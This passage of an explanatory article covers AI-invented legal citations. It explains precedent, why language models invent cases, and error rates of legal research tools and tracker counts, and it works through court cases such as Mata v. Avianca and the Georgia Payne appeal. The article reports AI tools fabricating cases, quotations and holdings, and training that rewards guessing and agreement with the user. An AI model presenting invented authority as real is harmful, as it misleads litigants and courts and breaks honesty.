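# How AI-Invented Legal Authorities Damage the Administration of Justice

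## What a precedent is and what a hallucinated authority is

A hallucinated authority is a court decision, statute or other legal source that an AI tool has invented, or a real source to which the tool has attached a quotation, holding or citation that does not belong to it. Lawyers and people conducting their own cases have put such authorities before courts since 2023, and some have ended up in judgments. By October 2026 one public tracker listed 2,203 court matters, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a study of how AI systems handle missing legal sources. The problem became widely known through *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York injury claim. In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, federal judge P. Kevin Castel (2023) penalized two lawyers and their firm for relying on decisions that the chatbot ChatGPT had made up. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, describe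 made-up citations as rare before language models, but they point to a 2009 court document from Puerto Rico that discusses one.

### Precedent and citation

In common law systems, such as those of the United States, England and Wales, India and Australia, courts make much of the law by deciding cases. A decision that settles a legal question becomes a precedent, which later courts ordinarily follow when they face the same question. Whether a later court must follow it depends on where that court sits. A decision binds the courts below the one that made it, so all other Indian courts must follow the Supreme Court of India. In the US federal system, a court of appeals binds only the trial courts in its own region, or circuit. Elsewhere its decisions are only persuasive, meaning a judge may adopt their reasoning or decline to.

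Only the rule on which a judgment's outcome depended is binding. Lawyers call this rule the holding or, in England, the *ratio decidendi*. Judges seldom label it, so later readers have to work it out from the facts and the reasoning. They can get it wrong in good faith, which is one reason an invented holding can pass for an honest misreading. A ruling's influence also depends on more than its formal status. In *Hart v. Massanari* (2001), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, defended its rule that unpublished rulings are not binding. It also remarked that another court's decision was still persuasive even though that court had since vacated, or canceled, it.

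A citation identifies a decision and where to find it. In *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019), one of the cases cited in the *Mata* filing, the numbers refer to page 1339 of volume 925 of the Federal Reporter, third series. The parentheses contain the court, which is the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, and the year. The citation is correctly formatted, but the case does not exist. Modern English judgments have a year, a court code and a running number instead, and the research service Westlaw issues its own numbers. A careful lawyer also gives the page on which the relevant passage appears.

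Editors select some judgments for the law reports. D'Avola's *The Curious Case of the Cases That Were Not* explains that at ICLR, which publishes the official English series, a legally qualified reporter and then a team of desk editors check every authority that appears in the judgment or the argument. Thousands of other English judgments go online each year through The National Archives without these checks. American lawyers mostly read cases on Westlaw or Lexis, which both charge for access. Liu and colleagues note that free collections such as CourtListener have incomplete coverage and sometimes lack the page numbers of the printed reports. Westlaw and Lexis also run citators, which list the later decisions that cite a case and show how those decisions treat it. Their lists differ somewhat. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives 289 citations of *Mata* in Shepard's, the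 Lexis citator, and 265 in Westlaw's KeyCite.

Judges normally assume that the cases cited in a brief exist, because whoever signs the brief is responsible for it. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the signer, whether a lawyer or a self-represented litigant, certifies after reasonable inquiry that the brief's legal claims are supported by existing law or a serious argument for changing it. New York's professional rules forbid lawyers to knowingly make a false statement of law to a court or leave one uncorrected. In England, as D'Avola reports, the High Court stated in 2025 that lawyers who research with AI have a professional duty to check the results before using them. Trust also saves a great deal of work. The longest appellate brief that Liu and colleagues collected ran to 193 pages and contained more than 1,000 citations. Opponents have a reason to look for mistakes,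 but courts acknowledge that opposing counsel, law clerks and judges are all badly placed to do the checking that a filer has skipped.

### Why a model produces a case that does not exist

A language model learns from a very large body of text which sequences of words are likely. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains how this leads to plausible falsehoods. A model can learn spelling and grammar from examples because they follow patterns, but arbitrary facts don't. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays, and if the date appeared once or never in the training text, the model can only produce something that looks like a date. The paper proves that, for facts of this kind, the error rate after the first stage of training should be at least about the share of facts that appeared exactly once in the training text. If a fifth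 of the birthdays appeared exactly once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthday questions wrong. The result assumes that the model's probabilities are well calibrated, as they tend to be after the first stage of training.

The false *Varghese* citation closely fits the account given by Kalai and colleagues, although they do not discuss case citations. The part that follows a regular pattern is correct, since volume 925 of the Federal Reporter does contain decisions from 2019. The page on which a case appears is arbitrary, and that part of the citation is wrong because the page belongs to *J.D. v. Azar*, a ruling of a different appeals court.

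Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage this because they give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores a tenth of a point on average, while admitting ignorance scores zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for abstaining. The researchers propose stated penalties for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses nine points, guessing raises the average score only when the model is more than 90 percent confident. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a further pressure from training on human ratings, because raters prefer answers that agree with them. A lawyer who asks for cases in support of a position may be inviting this kind of agreement.

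Researchers disagree about whether hallucination can be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites a proof by Xu and colleagues (2024) that no language model can be free of hallucination on every input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system could easily avoid hallucinating by answering from a fixed store of facts and otherwise declining. They seem to disagree partly about whether declining counts as a failure. In legal research it mostly would not, because "no case found" is a useful answer.

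Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight successive versions of ChatGPT, each the free default at the time, and checked more than 8,000 case citations. The early GPT-3.5 versions got about 25 percent wrong. The rate fell to 1.23 percent with the GPT-4o releases of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 percent with GPT-5.1 in late 2025, the last version tested. They counted only cases that do not exist and names that do not match their citations, so misquotations and misstatements would add to these rates. They did not test any 2026 models.

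### Why a search tool can still misstate a real case

Legal publishers have tried to solve the problem by connecting the model to a database. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches for documents that seem relevant to the question, then gives them to the model along with the question. The model no longer has to reproduce a citation from training. But the search may return the wrong documents, and even when it returns the right ones, the model's answer may not match them.

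Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put just over 200 legal questions to three such products from Lexis and from Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. The products made a false statement or cited a source that did not support the point in 17 to 33 percent of their answers, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research did worst. In one example, Lexis+ AI was asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real order by another judge, probably because the search had matched the word "Luther". In another, it answered a question about abortion law by applying the test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. It cited a later case that described *Casey*, and the citator showed a favorable signal beside the citation because no court had overturned that later case.

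Those products date from early 2024, and beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* cautions against applying the figures to their successors. It also reports that in April 2026 a federal appeals court, in *United States v. Farris*, found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with a newer Westlaw product, CoCounsel. One brief does not establish an error rate, but it shows that the problem persisted beyond the versions studied. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested newer models outside case law in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, building eight search-and-answer systems on European data protection law and a French-language civil code. Between 8 and 48 percent of answers contained at least one claim that the reference material contradicted or did not support. Most of the faulty answers contained only one such claim among sound ones. Kalai and colleagues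 predict that some such errors will remain, because models are still rewarded for guessing when a search finds nothing decisive.

### Four kinds of false authority

A Lexis representative, whom UNC Law Library quotes, sorts false authorities into four kinds, and the examples below follow that division.

- An invented case. In a Nevada federal case in 2025 a self-represented plaintiff cited *Graham v. Nyquist* (1974). Liu and colleagues give it as an example of a citation that matches no real decision.
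- An invented case name on a real citation. The text of the false *Varghese* opinion relies on *Holliday v. Atl. Capital Corp.*, 738 F.2d 1153. A reader who goes to that page, as Castel did, finds *Gibbs v. Maxwell House*.
- An invented quotation from a real case. A plaintiff in Colorado quoted the Supreme Court's decision in *Chambers v. NASCO* (1991) as recognizing "the inherent power to police themselves and to sanction bad-faith litigation conduct". *Chambers* does concern a court's inherent power to punish misconduct, but Liu and colleagues report that the sentence is not in it.
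- An invented holding. A defense lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* (2007) for what a plaintiff must prove about the content and origin of a defamatory statement. According to Liu and colleagues, the decision is real and contains no such ruling.

The barrister Matthew Lee's *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority* uses a finer classification, with eight types. One is a correct statement of law supported by an invented case, where the judge may reach the right result by relying on a case that does not exist. Another is a real source that already contains someone else's false authority, so a lawyer who checks only whether the source exists will pass the error on.

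Invented holdings are the hardest of the four to notice. Anyone with a complete database can check in about a minute whether a case exists and its name matches, and can search the judgment for a quotation, but checking a holding requires reading and understanding the judgment. For this reason, Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than outright fabrication. Lee doubts that current technical measures alone can deal with them. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) observes that crediting a single legal standard to the wrong case can change an analysis while the prose still reads plausibly.

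Experiments with AI checkers mostly support this, though the results for quotations were mixed. Nearly all the models that Liu and colleagues tested found more than 80 percent of the invented cases and mismatched names. GPT-5, which caught the most errors, found 95 percent of the altered quotations but only 83 percent of the altered holdings, while weaker models found around half of each. However, a CourtListener lookup returned nothing for 132 genuine citations in the same test, so a person without a paid subscription cannot treat a failed search as proof that a case was invented.

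### *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because it was filed after the two-year limit set by the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Steven Schwartz, who did the work for Mata, practiced in state courts and was not admitted to the federal court hearing the case, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the papers. Their firm's research subscription gave limited access to federal cases, and Schwartz turned to ChatGPT, which he took for a kind of super search engine. He asked it to argue that a defendant's bankruptcy pauses the time limit, then for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases, and it produced them. LoDuca filed the resulting papers on March 1, 2023, without reading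 any of the decisions they cited.

If *Miller v. United Airlines* had been a real Second Circuit decision, it would have been binding on Judge Castel's court. *Varghese* was attributed to the Eleventh Circuit, so even if it had been real, Castel could have found it persuasive but would not have had to follow it.

Avianca's lawyers looked up the cases and stated in a five-page reply on March 15 that they could not find most of them, and that the few they had found did not support the points at issue. Castel also searched without success, and on April 11 and 12 he ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca got more time by falsely telling the court that he was on vacation, when it was Schwartz who was away. On April 25 LoDuca and Schwartz submitted purported excerpts from the decisions, also written by ChatGPT. *Varghese* begins as a claim over one man's death and turns into another man's complaint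 that an airline refused to let him board. *Petersen v. Iran Air* cites itself as precedent. Schwartz had already looked for *Varghese* and failed to find it, but had kept quiet. He later testified that he thought the case might be unpublished or difficult to get. Neither lawyer admitted the truth until May 25, after Castel had ordered LoDuca to show why he should not face sanctions.

On June 22 Castel found that both men had acted in bad faith and held them and the firm jointly liable for a single $5,000 penalty. He also required them to write to Mata and to each judge named as an author in the fake opinions. He based the sanctions partly on their conduct after the filing, writing that the record would look quite different if they had come clean soon after Avianca's reply or his own orders. The court also dismissed Mata's claim, the legal news site Above the Law reported. Castel attached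 the text of *Varghese* to his ruling as an exhibit, with a warning against citing it, but Westlaw and Lexis at first included live links in the text.

The researcher Damien Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes a case earlier than *Mata*. In *Nash v. Director of Public Prosecutions*, an Australian appeal from May 2023, the judges found a self-represented man's authorities fictitious and wondered whether ChatGPT had helped him. But *Mata* is the case that the profession noticed and that later courts cite. Charlotin counts three kinds of error in it: ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented decisions.

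Castel opened his ruling with a list of the harms that fake opinions do. The opposing party spends time and money exposing them, and the court loses time it needs for other work. The client may miss arguments that real precedents would have supported. Fake opinions may damage the reputations of the judges and courts whose names appear on them, and of parties they describe as doing things they never did. People grow more cynical about lawyers and the courts. Finally, a future litigant might defy a real ruling by pretending to doubt its authenticity.

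This is one judge's reasoning from one case, and he described several of the harms only as possibilities. *Mata* documents the burden on the opponent and on the court, which had to search for the cases, issue a string of orders, hold a hearing and write a 34-page decision. Avianca did not ask for its legal fees, so nobody calculated what the fake cases cost it. Castel expressly excluded delay from the harms in this instance. He also recorded an example of how easily a false authority spreads. The lawyers whom Schwartz and the firm had hired to defend them listed three of the fake cases in their own brief's table of authorities before catching the mistake.

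The list does not include damage to case law, and no court had relied on the false cases in *Mata*. D'Avola adds this harm from an English perspective. If a fake citation slips unnoticed into one of the thousands of unreported judgments, a later litigant can cite that judgment as precedent for the point, and a real case then supports the invented one.

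## How many cases are known, and what the counts leave out

Most published figures on hallucinated authorities come from Charlotin's database, which contained 2,334 cases on November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). About two thirds of the entries are American. The software company Vaquill AI (2026) found 1,492 US entries among the 2,184 it downloaded in mid-October. Charlotin told Robert that the database covers the United States particularly well because court information is easier to obtain there, so the American share partly reflects access to records.

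Charlotin began compiling the list in April 2025 and worked backward to earlier decisions. The list grew from 149 cases on June 9, 2025, to 690 on December 16, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). Charlotin's own page showed 1,455 on May 17, 2026. Langham's *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (2026) counted 11 US entries from 2023, 37 from 2024, 524 from 2025 and 668 from 2026 up to July 27. Self-represented litigants accounted for 59 percent of the US entries in 2025 and 61 percent in 2026, and lawyers for nearly all the rest.

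The quarterly count then fell during 2026. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November, which at that pace would reach about 200 by the end of December. *Commit or Abstain?* stated in October that the cases keep growing, but it cited the running total and the 1,264 entries from 2026 as a whole, neither of which could show a slowdown within the year.

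Part of the fall may disappear as late entries come in. In late January 2026 Charlotin's list had 912 cases, at least 50 of them decided that month. The November figures imply about 944 decisions from before 2026, so Charlotin must have added more than 80 of those after the January count. Late entries will probably raise the totals for recent quarters too, although the third quarter would need 86 more cases to match the first.

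### What each list counts

Each entry in Charlotin's database is a decision. Charlotin includes a decision if the court discussed the use of AI at some length and concluded, openly or by implication, that one side had relied on hallucinated material. Charlotin also includes some decisions in which AI use was only alleged, and describes this as a judgment call. One entry may cover a single misquotation or, as with *Mata*, ten invented cases. A few entries have nothing to do with false authorities. The earliest, from Brazil in April 2023, concerns a fable that a lawyer wrote with ChatGPT and submitted to the country's electoral court. The database also includes cases that ended with only a warning, as 20 of the 50 entries from January 2026 did.

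Lexis and Westlaw both attach a warning to decisions that discuss or cite a suspected false authority, which allows a partial comparison. UNC Law Library counted these warnings on June 5, 2026, and compared them with Charlotin's US figures from the start of that month.

| US decisions, early June 2026 | Federal | State | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin | about 720 | about 340 | 1,058 |
| Lexis warnings | 673 | 216 | 889 |
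| Westlaw warnings | 645 | 152 | 797 |

The three lists have nearly the same number of federal decisions. Most of the difference in their totals comes from the state courts, where Westlaw has fewer than half as many decisions as Charlotin. Publishers can put warnings only on decisions in their own collections, which probably have fewer orders from state trial courts than from federal ones. Charlotin also accepts referrals from readers and includes material such as fabricated exhibits. The warnings may also be slightly undercounted, because both publishers had recently changed the wording and the new Lexis notice was not yet searchable. The totals alone do not show how many decisions the lists share.

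Matthew Lee keeps a separate tracker for the United Kingdom. It reached 100 entries on October 28, 2026 (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026), up from 76 in early September (Lee, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, 2026). In February 2025 he knew of two or three cases. Of the 100 entries, 24 come from employment tribunals, 21 from the First-tier Tribunal, which hears tax, immigration and many other disputes with public bodies, and 16 from the Upper Tribunal above it. Another 17 come from the High Court, seven from the Intellectual Property Office and one from the Court of Appeal.

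Lee provisionally attributes 64 entries to self-represented litigants, a group that includes companies without a lawyer and lawyers acting for themselves. Another 18 involve lawyers and their firms, and the remaining 18 are mixed or unclear. Lee uses a looser test for inclusion than Charlotin, counting confirmed, suspected and disputed cases. He warns that an entry does not establish that anyone used AI. His total may also exceed the number of judgments, because he counts research entries.

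The Bureau of Investigative Journalism made a narrower British count. It searched published judgments and found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026, according to a Guardian report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). The Bureau covered one year and left out Scotland and Northern Ireland, but those limits may not explain the whole gap between its count and Lee's, since Lee added 24 entries in eight weeks. The Bureau also looked for other problems with AI. In one of its cases, a police officer had asked Microsoft's Copilot for a victim's statement that would make a judge weep.

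### The lawyers on the list

*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examines the lawyers in these cases. Pfefferkorn took the US entries from Charlotin's database on October 9, 2025, kept those involving lawyers, paralegals or federal defenders, and removed three that did not belong, leaving 114 cases with orders dating from June 2023 to October 7, 2025. Pfefferkorn read the orders to see which side had filed the errors and checked the docket when an order did not name the lawyer. Pfefferkorn took firm sizes from websites and directories, and sometimes guessed who practiced alone.

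The cases involved 129 firms and offices. Of these, 90 percent were small: 65 were lawyers practicing alone and 51 were firms of two to 25 lawyers. Another 11 were firms with more than 25 lawyers, and two were government offices. The errors came from the plaintiff's side in 64 cases and the defendant's side in 35, and the other 15 cases fit neither category. Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, including one whom courts criticized in four cases within 30 days.

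These results cover only the lawyers who were caught. They do not show that small firms make more such errors per filing, because nobody knows how many of the filings in similar cases came from small firms. Pfefferkorn describes the American profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so a high share was likely even if their error rate was no higher. Detection could also skew the numbers, because a defendant whose lawyers have full database subscriptions may be better placed to expose errors by a plaintiff's small firm than the other way round.

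Only 34 of the 114 cases identified the AI tool used. Some version of ChatGPT was involved in 18 of them, followed by Westlaw's products in six and Anthropic's Claude in five. Vaquill AI repeated the count a year later. By then the US entries involving lawyers had grown to 587, of which 117 named a tool. About half of those again named ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 named a product sold to lawyers. ChatGPT may lead only because more lawyers use it.

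### Errors that never reach a list

A false authority enters these counts only after someone has noticed it, a court has written about it and the compiler has found the decision. It can be missed at any of these steps. Two self-represented opponents may both lack a paid database to check citations. A judge may ignore a doubtful citation and decide on other grounds, or the parties may settle before anyone checks. A librarian at UNC Law Library found it somewhat chilling that "we are only seeing the instances when someone got caught".

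Many more cases are missing from the counts because the judgments are not published. The County Court hears most civil claims in England and Wales but publishes few of its judgments, and it supplied only five of Lee's 100 entries. Employment tribunals, which routinely publish their decisions online, supplied almost five times as many. The difference probably has more to do with publication than with the habits of the people who appear in each.

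The lists can also include errors that AI did not cause, because courts often infer AI use from the kind of error. For 44 of the 50 decisions from January 2026, Charlotin records the tool as "Implied", and for three more as "Unidentified". The inference is usually reasonable for an invented case, since these were rare before language models, but it is weaker for a wrong volume number or a slightly altered quotation. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, reports that an AI checker found more than ten citation errors that people had made without AI in appellate briefs from 2012 to 2021. One brief cited volume 216 of the Federal Reporter for a case in volume 276.

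In *State v. Smith*, decided on December 4, 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a defense brief filed in a criminal appeal. The lawyer admitted that the cases did not exist and could not explain them, but denied using generative AI to write that part of the brief. The court did not determine where they had come from. Axis Intelligence's LLM Production Incident Tracker nevertheless recorded generative AI as the system responsible, as Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) pointed out.

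The largest gap in the counts is that they don't show what share of filings contains false authorities. Liu and colleagues cite official statistics showing 633,000 civil cases pending in the US federal courts in 2025. All the US entries for that year, including those from state courts, come to fewer than one per thousand of those cases. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) described an earlier total as tiny compared with the volume of litigation, and Charlotin told Robert that there are not that many cases, all things considered. But this ratio compares errors that courts reported with cases in which no researcher checked most of the citations. To estimate how common false authorities are, someone would have to check every citation in a random sample of recent filings, which nobody did for these counts.

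### Error rates in legal research tools

Tests of the tools avoid this problem, because the researchers know how many questions they asked and can check every answer. Their limitation is that an error becomes a false authority in court only if the user copies it without checking.

The best-known error rates, the 17 to 33 percent that Magesh and colleagues found, are now out of date. In their tests of 2024 products, Lexis+ AI answered 65 percent of the questions accurately and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42 percent. No independent error rate appears to have been published for either product's successor.

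Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) came close to filling that gap. The benchmarking company put 200 US legal research questions to ChatGPT, three legal AI products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and a group of lawyers. An answer counted as accurate only if it was substantively correct and contained nothing incorrect. LawNext's *Vals AI’s Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reported that the four AI products scored within four points of one another overall and did at least as well as the lawyers. The overall score also included measures other than accuracy. Alexi's press release on Business Wire put the product's accuracy at 80 percent, against 71 percent for the lawyers.

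About a fifth of Alexi's answers failed the test, though an answer can fail without containing a hallucination. The lawyers' result shows that unaided research also goes wrong, even if people seldom invent a case. The results do not represent the products most lawyers use. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that the market leaders were missing, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. If vendors can withdraw after seeing their scores, the published results may make the industry look better than it is.

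The most recent measurement, by Das and colleagues, is from August 2026. They built their own systems, so their figures are not error rates for any commercial product, but they show how much a system's search method matters. With GPT-5 writing the answers, switching from a keyword search to a search by meaning raised the share of faulty answers about European data protection law from 20 to 36 percent, and about the French-language civil code from 8 to 22 percent. Questions that contained a false assumption were especially likely to produce errors. Questions written from an expert's point of view generally led to fewer errors than those written from an ordinary citizen's, which puts people without lawyers at a disadvantage.

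For chatbots without a legal database, the latest available figure is from Liu and colleagues, who found that 6.57 percent of GPT-5.1's citations were false. The documents they requested contained about 11 citations on average, so a low rate per citation can still mean a high rate per document. If each citation is false with probability *p*, independently of the others, a document with *n* citations contains at least one false one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 11 citations, that is 53 percent at GPT-5.1's rate and 13 percent at the 1.23 percent rate of the best GPT-4o releases. Errors probably cluster in practice, which would lower both figures. But newer models also cite more cases per document, and at the GPT-4o rate, a document with 22 citations would have a 24 percent chance of containing a false one.

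### Why the count rises and falls

The number of known cases is roughly the number of filings written with AI, multiplied by the share that contain an uncorrected false authority, multiplied by the share of those that a court reports and a compiler finds. Suppose, hypothetically, that people submit 100,000 AI-assisted filings, that 2 percent contain an uncorrected false authority, and that 10 percent of those are reported and found. The list grows by 200 cases. If any one of the three numbers doubled, the list would grow by 400, and readers couldn't tell from the total which one had changed.

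There is good evidence that AI use has grown. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a University of Miami study of about 2.8 million federal filings, found a marked increase in people suing without a lawyer since generative AI became widely available. The researchers then checked these plaintiffs' complaints in civil rights and certain other statutory cases for signs of AI drafting, excluding those on standard forms. They classed 13.9 percent as AI-drafted, after adjusting for how often the same test flagged complaints from before generative AI. These complaints contained more citations than the others and came disproportionately from first-time filers. More filings with more citations would produce more false authorities even if the models had not become less accurate.

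The effect of better detection is harder to measure. eDiscovery Today argued in December 2025 that better detection could not explain the surge, because it should also have turned up many cases from 2023 and 2024. That argument rules out the possibility that Charlotin was merely catching up on old decisions. Judges and opponents may still have become more alert, because they check the briefs in front of them and have little reason to reopen closed cases. New software can also add entries. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, a federal case in Kansas, the court gave a warning without establishing whether the brief contained any hallucination. Charlotin ran the brief through PelAIkan, a checker he developed, which identified at least two.

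The fall during 2026 is just as open to interpretation. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, which is plausible, although the published tests do not cover the models of late 2026. AI use has hardly declined, so if the fall is real, something else must have changed. Part of the change could be in the kind of error. Invented cases are the most common type in the database and the easiest to notice. If newer tools invent fewer cases but still attach invented holdings to real ones, the count would fall faster than the actual number of errors.

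## How a false authority gets into a court order

Several people have usually had a chance to look up a false authority before a judge signs an order containing it, starting with the person who used the AI tool, then any colleague who reuses or signs the draft, the opponent, the judge's staff and finally the judge. In *Mata* the opponent and the judge both looked up the invented cases, so those cases never got beyond the filings. In most of the cases below, false authorities got into an order, and in two they got part of the way there. This happened because a judge signed a ruling that a lawyer had written, lawyers copied from one another, or the judge's own staff had used AI.

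### Orders that lawyers write

Judges in many American state courts commonly rely on lawyers to draft their orders, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* explains. One side's lawyer, often the winner's, sends the judge a proposed order, which the judge can sign unchanged, edit or replace. This saves busy courts a good deal of work, but it also means that the reasoning and citations in a judge's order may be an advocate's. A lawyer who has put a false authority in a brief is likely to reuse it in the proposed order.

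In *Shahid v. Esaam*, Judge Jeffrey Watkins (2025) observed for the Georgia Court of Appeals that a trial court order relying on two nonexistent cases appeared to be the work of Diana Lynch, the lawyer who had cited them. Her client, Sufyan Esaam, filed for divorce in Georgia in April 2022 and notified his wife, Nimat Shahid, by publication, a method courts allow when nobody can find the other spouse. The court granted the divorce that July. In October 2023 Shahid asked it to reopen the case, saying that she had moved to Texas after the separation and that Esaam had not tried hard enough to trace her. Lynch filed a response that cited the two nonexistent cases, along with five other bogus citations. After a hearing, the trial court refused to reopen the divorce, relying on the same two cases in its order.

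Lynch could have checked the two cases before filing the response and again before drafting the order. Shahid's side could have looked them up after reading the response, and the judge could have done so after reading either document. It is not known why nobody did. The Court of Appeals corrects legal errors and does not hear evidence, so it made no finding about who or what put the cases into the order.

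Shahid pointed out the fictitious cases when she applied to appeal and again in her brief. Lynch did not respond to this, and 11 of the 15 citations in her own brief were to cases that did not exist or had nothing to do with the argument. Lynch cited one, a supposed 2009 decision called *Johnson v. Johnson*, to support a request for legal fees for the appeal, although Georgia's courts had held for more than 30 years that the statute she invoked does not cover such fees. The judges could only speculate that AI had produced the brief. On June 30, 2025, they fined Lynch $2,500, the most their rules allow, vacated the trial court's order and told it to hold a new hearing.

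Shahid had not supplied a transcript of the hearing, and without one a Georgia appeal court normally presumes that the trial court followed the law. Watkins held that two nonexistent cases on the face of the order were enough to defeat that presumption. If Lynch had cited them only in her brief and left them out of the order, the ruling might well have survived.

Ten weeks later, on September 12, 2025, a Georgia trial court issued another order containing false authorities, this time in a murder case. Hannah Payne was serving life in prison plus 13 years for killing Kenneth Herring, a driver she had chased after he left the scene of a collision. She sought a new trial, arguing that her trial lawyer had failed to research two possible defenses. Deborah Leslie, an assistant district attorney, used AI software to write the State's briefs opposing a new trial and then the proposed order, and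 did not verify any of the citations. The trial court denied Payne a new trial in an order that Justice Benjamin Land (2026), in *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State*, describes as largely Leslie's work.

No one then pointed out the false citations for six months. The defense had the State's briefs and the order, but Land mentions no defense objection before the justices of the Georgia Supreme Court found the errors while reviewing the order for Payne's appeal. After both sides had finished arguing on March 18, 2026, Chief Justice Nels Peterson told Leslie that the order cited at least five cases that do not exist and at least five more that do not support the point, and that these citations included three invented quotations. Court TV's *Court that denied Hannah Payne new trial cited nonexistent cases* reports that Leslie said someone had revised the order after she submitted it, and that Peterson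 replied that the nonexistent cases were also in her own first brief against a new trial.

*Chief justice presses Clayton prosecutor about citing cases that don't exist* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) reports that Payne's lawyer, Andrew Fleischman, said there was "no question" that AI was responsible after he had looked more closely at the State's filings. He said that lawyers misread cases and quote them out of context, but only AI invents them.

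Two days after the argument, the court ordered the State to explain nine citations. Leslie admitted using AI and identified twelve more cases that did not support her arguments. The justices found that one of the twelve, *Bryant v. State*, does not seem to exist, and that she had overlooked another misused case, *Hamm v. State*. Both cases appeared in the trial court's order. She also withdrew nine authorities from her brief to the Supreme Court. Court TV's *Payne appeal sent back to trial court as justices sanction prosecutor* reports that she said the errors were unintentional and took full responsibility.

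On May 5, 2026, the court vacated the order and sent the case back for a new one, which neither side's lawyers may write. It suspended Leslie from practicing before it for six months and required her to complete 12 extra hours of legal education. It also admonished her and the district attorney's office. Two justices dissented from the last part, because a district attorney "must be able to trust and rely upon her staff". The majority strongly encouraged trial courts to review proposed orders carefully, bearing in mind that lawyers may have used AI to write them, but it did not tell the courts to stop accepting such drafts.

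A false authority can enter a court order when the losing side's lawyer drafts the order and copies the opponent's citation. This happened in a California case that AALRR's *A Plaintiff, a Defendant, and a Judge Walk Into an AI Trap* recounts. Joan Pablo Torres Campos wanted shared custody of a dog after his domestic partnership with Leslie Ann Munoz ended. Munoz's lawyer, her cousin Roxanne Chung Bonar, opposed him partly by citing *Marriage of Twigg*, supposedly a 1984 decision of the California Supreme Court. James Mixon's *Citation Laundering* (2026) traces *Twigg* to a Reddit article about pet custody battles. A paralegal friend sent the article to Munoz, who brought it to a family dinner that Bonar attended, and *Twigg* then went into Munoz's written statement to the court. The trial court ruled for Munoz. Torres's lawyer drafted the order and cited *Twigg* in it without looking the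 case up, and the judge signed it.

Torres's side raised the problem only later, while trying to revive an appeal that the court had dismissed for a missed deadline. The Court of Appeal held that by then he had lost the right to complain about it. Bonar first insisted that *Twigg* was real and supplied more invented citations for it. She eventually conceded that the case might have come from an AI tool.

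Mixon, a managing attorney at the California Court of Appeal, calls this process citation laundering. A false case looks more trustworthy each time it passes through a legitimate document, because each reader assumes an earlier reader checked it. Bonar offered the same explanation when she faced sanctions, writing that she had assumed the citations in the official record "had already been vetted". But she was trying to avoid a penalty, and her explanation doesn't account for why she relied on *Twigg* before it entered the record. The explanation fits Torres's lawyer and the judge better, because neither had any interest in promoting a false case and each had a document from someone else that cited it as real.

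### Copying from one lawyer to another

In England the judge normally writes the judgment, so a false authority gets in only if the judge misses it while writing the reasons. It can still spread through the case papers before then. The clearest example comes from two extradition appeals that the High Court heard together. Romania wanted Andreea-Maria Tobosaru to serve four months for selling fireworks without a license, and Ionut-Andrei Tofan to serve five months for several minor offenses. For extradition, English law requires a sentence of at least four months. Both sentences were long enough only because the Romanian courts had combined shorter ones. The lower-court judges had allowed extradition relying on *Pilecki v Poland*, a 2008 decision of the House of Lords, then the highest court.

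The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which represents foreign authorities in these proceedings, filed grounds of opposition on June 3, 2025. They cited *Vlad v Romania* and *Jeziorski v Poland* among the cases showing that courts still follow *Pilecki*. Neither case exists, as Mr Justice Sweeting (2026) records in *Andreea-Maria Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiolva, Romania*, though both had citations in the modern English form. Nine days later, the prosecution's junior barrister filed submissions that relied on them again. Nobody had noticed by September 18, when another judge considered the papers and gave permission for the appeals to go ahead.

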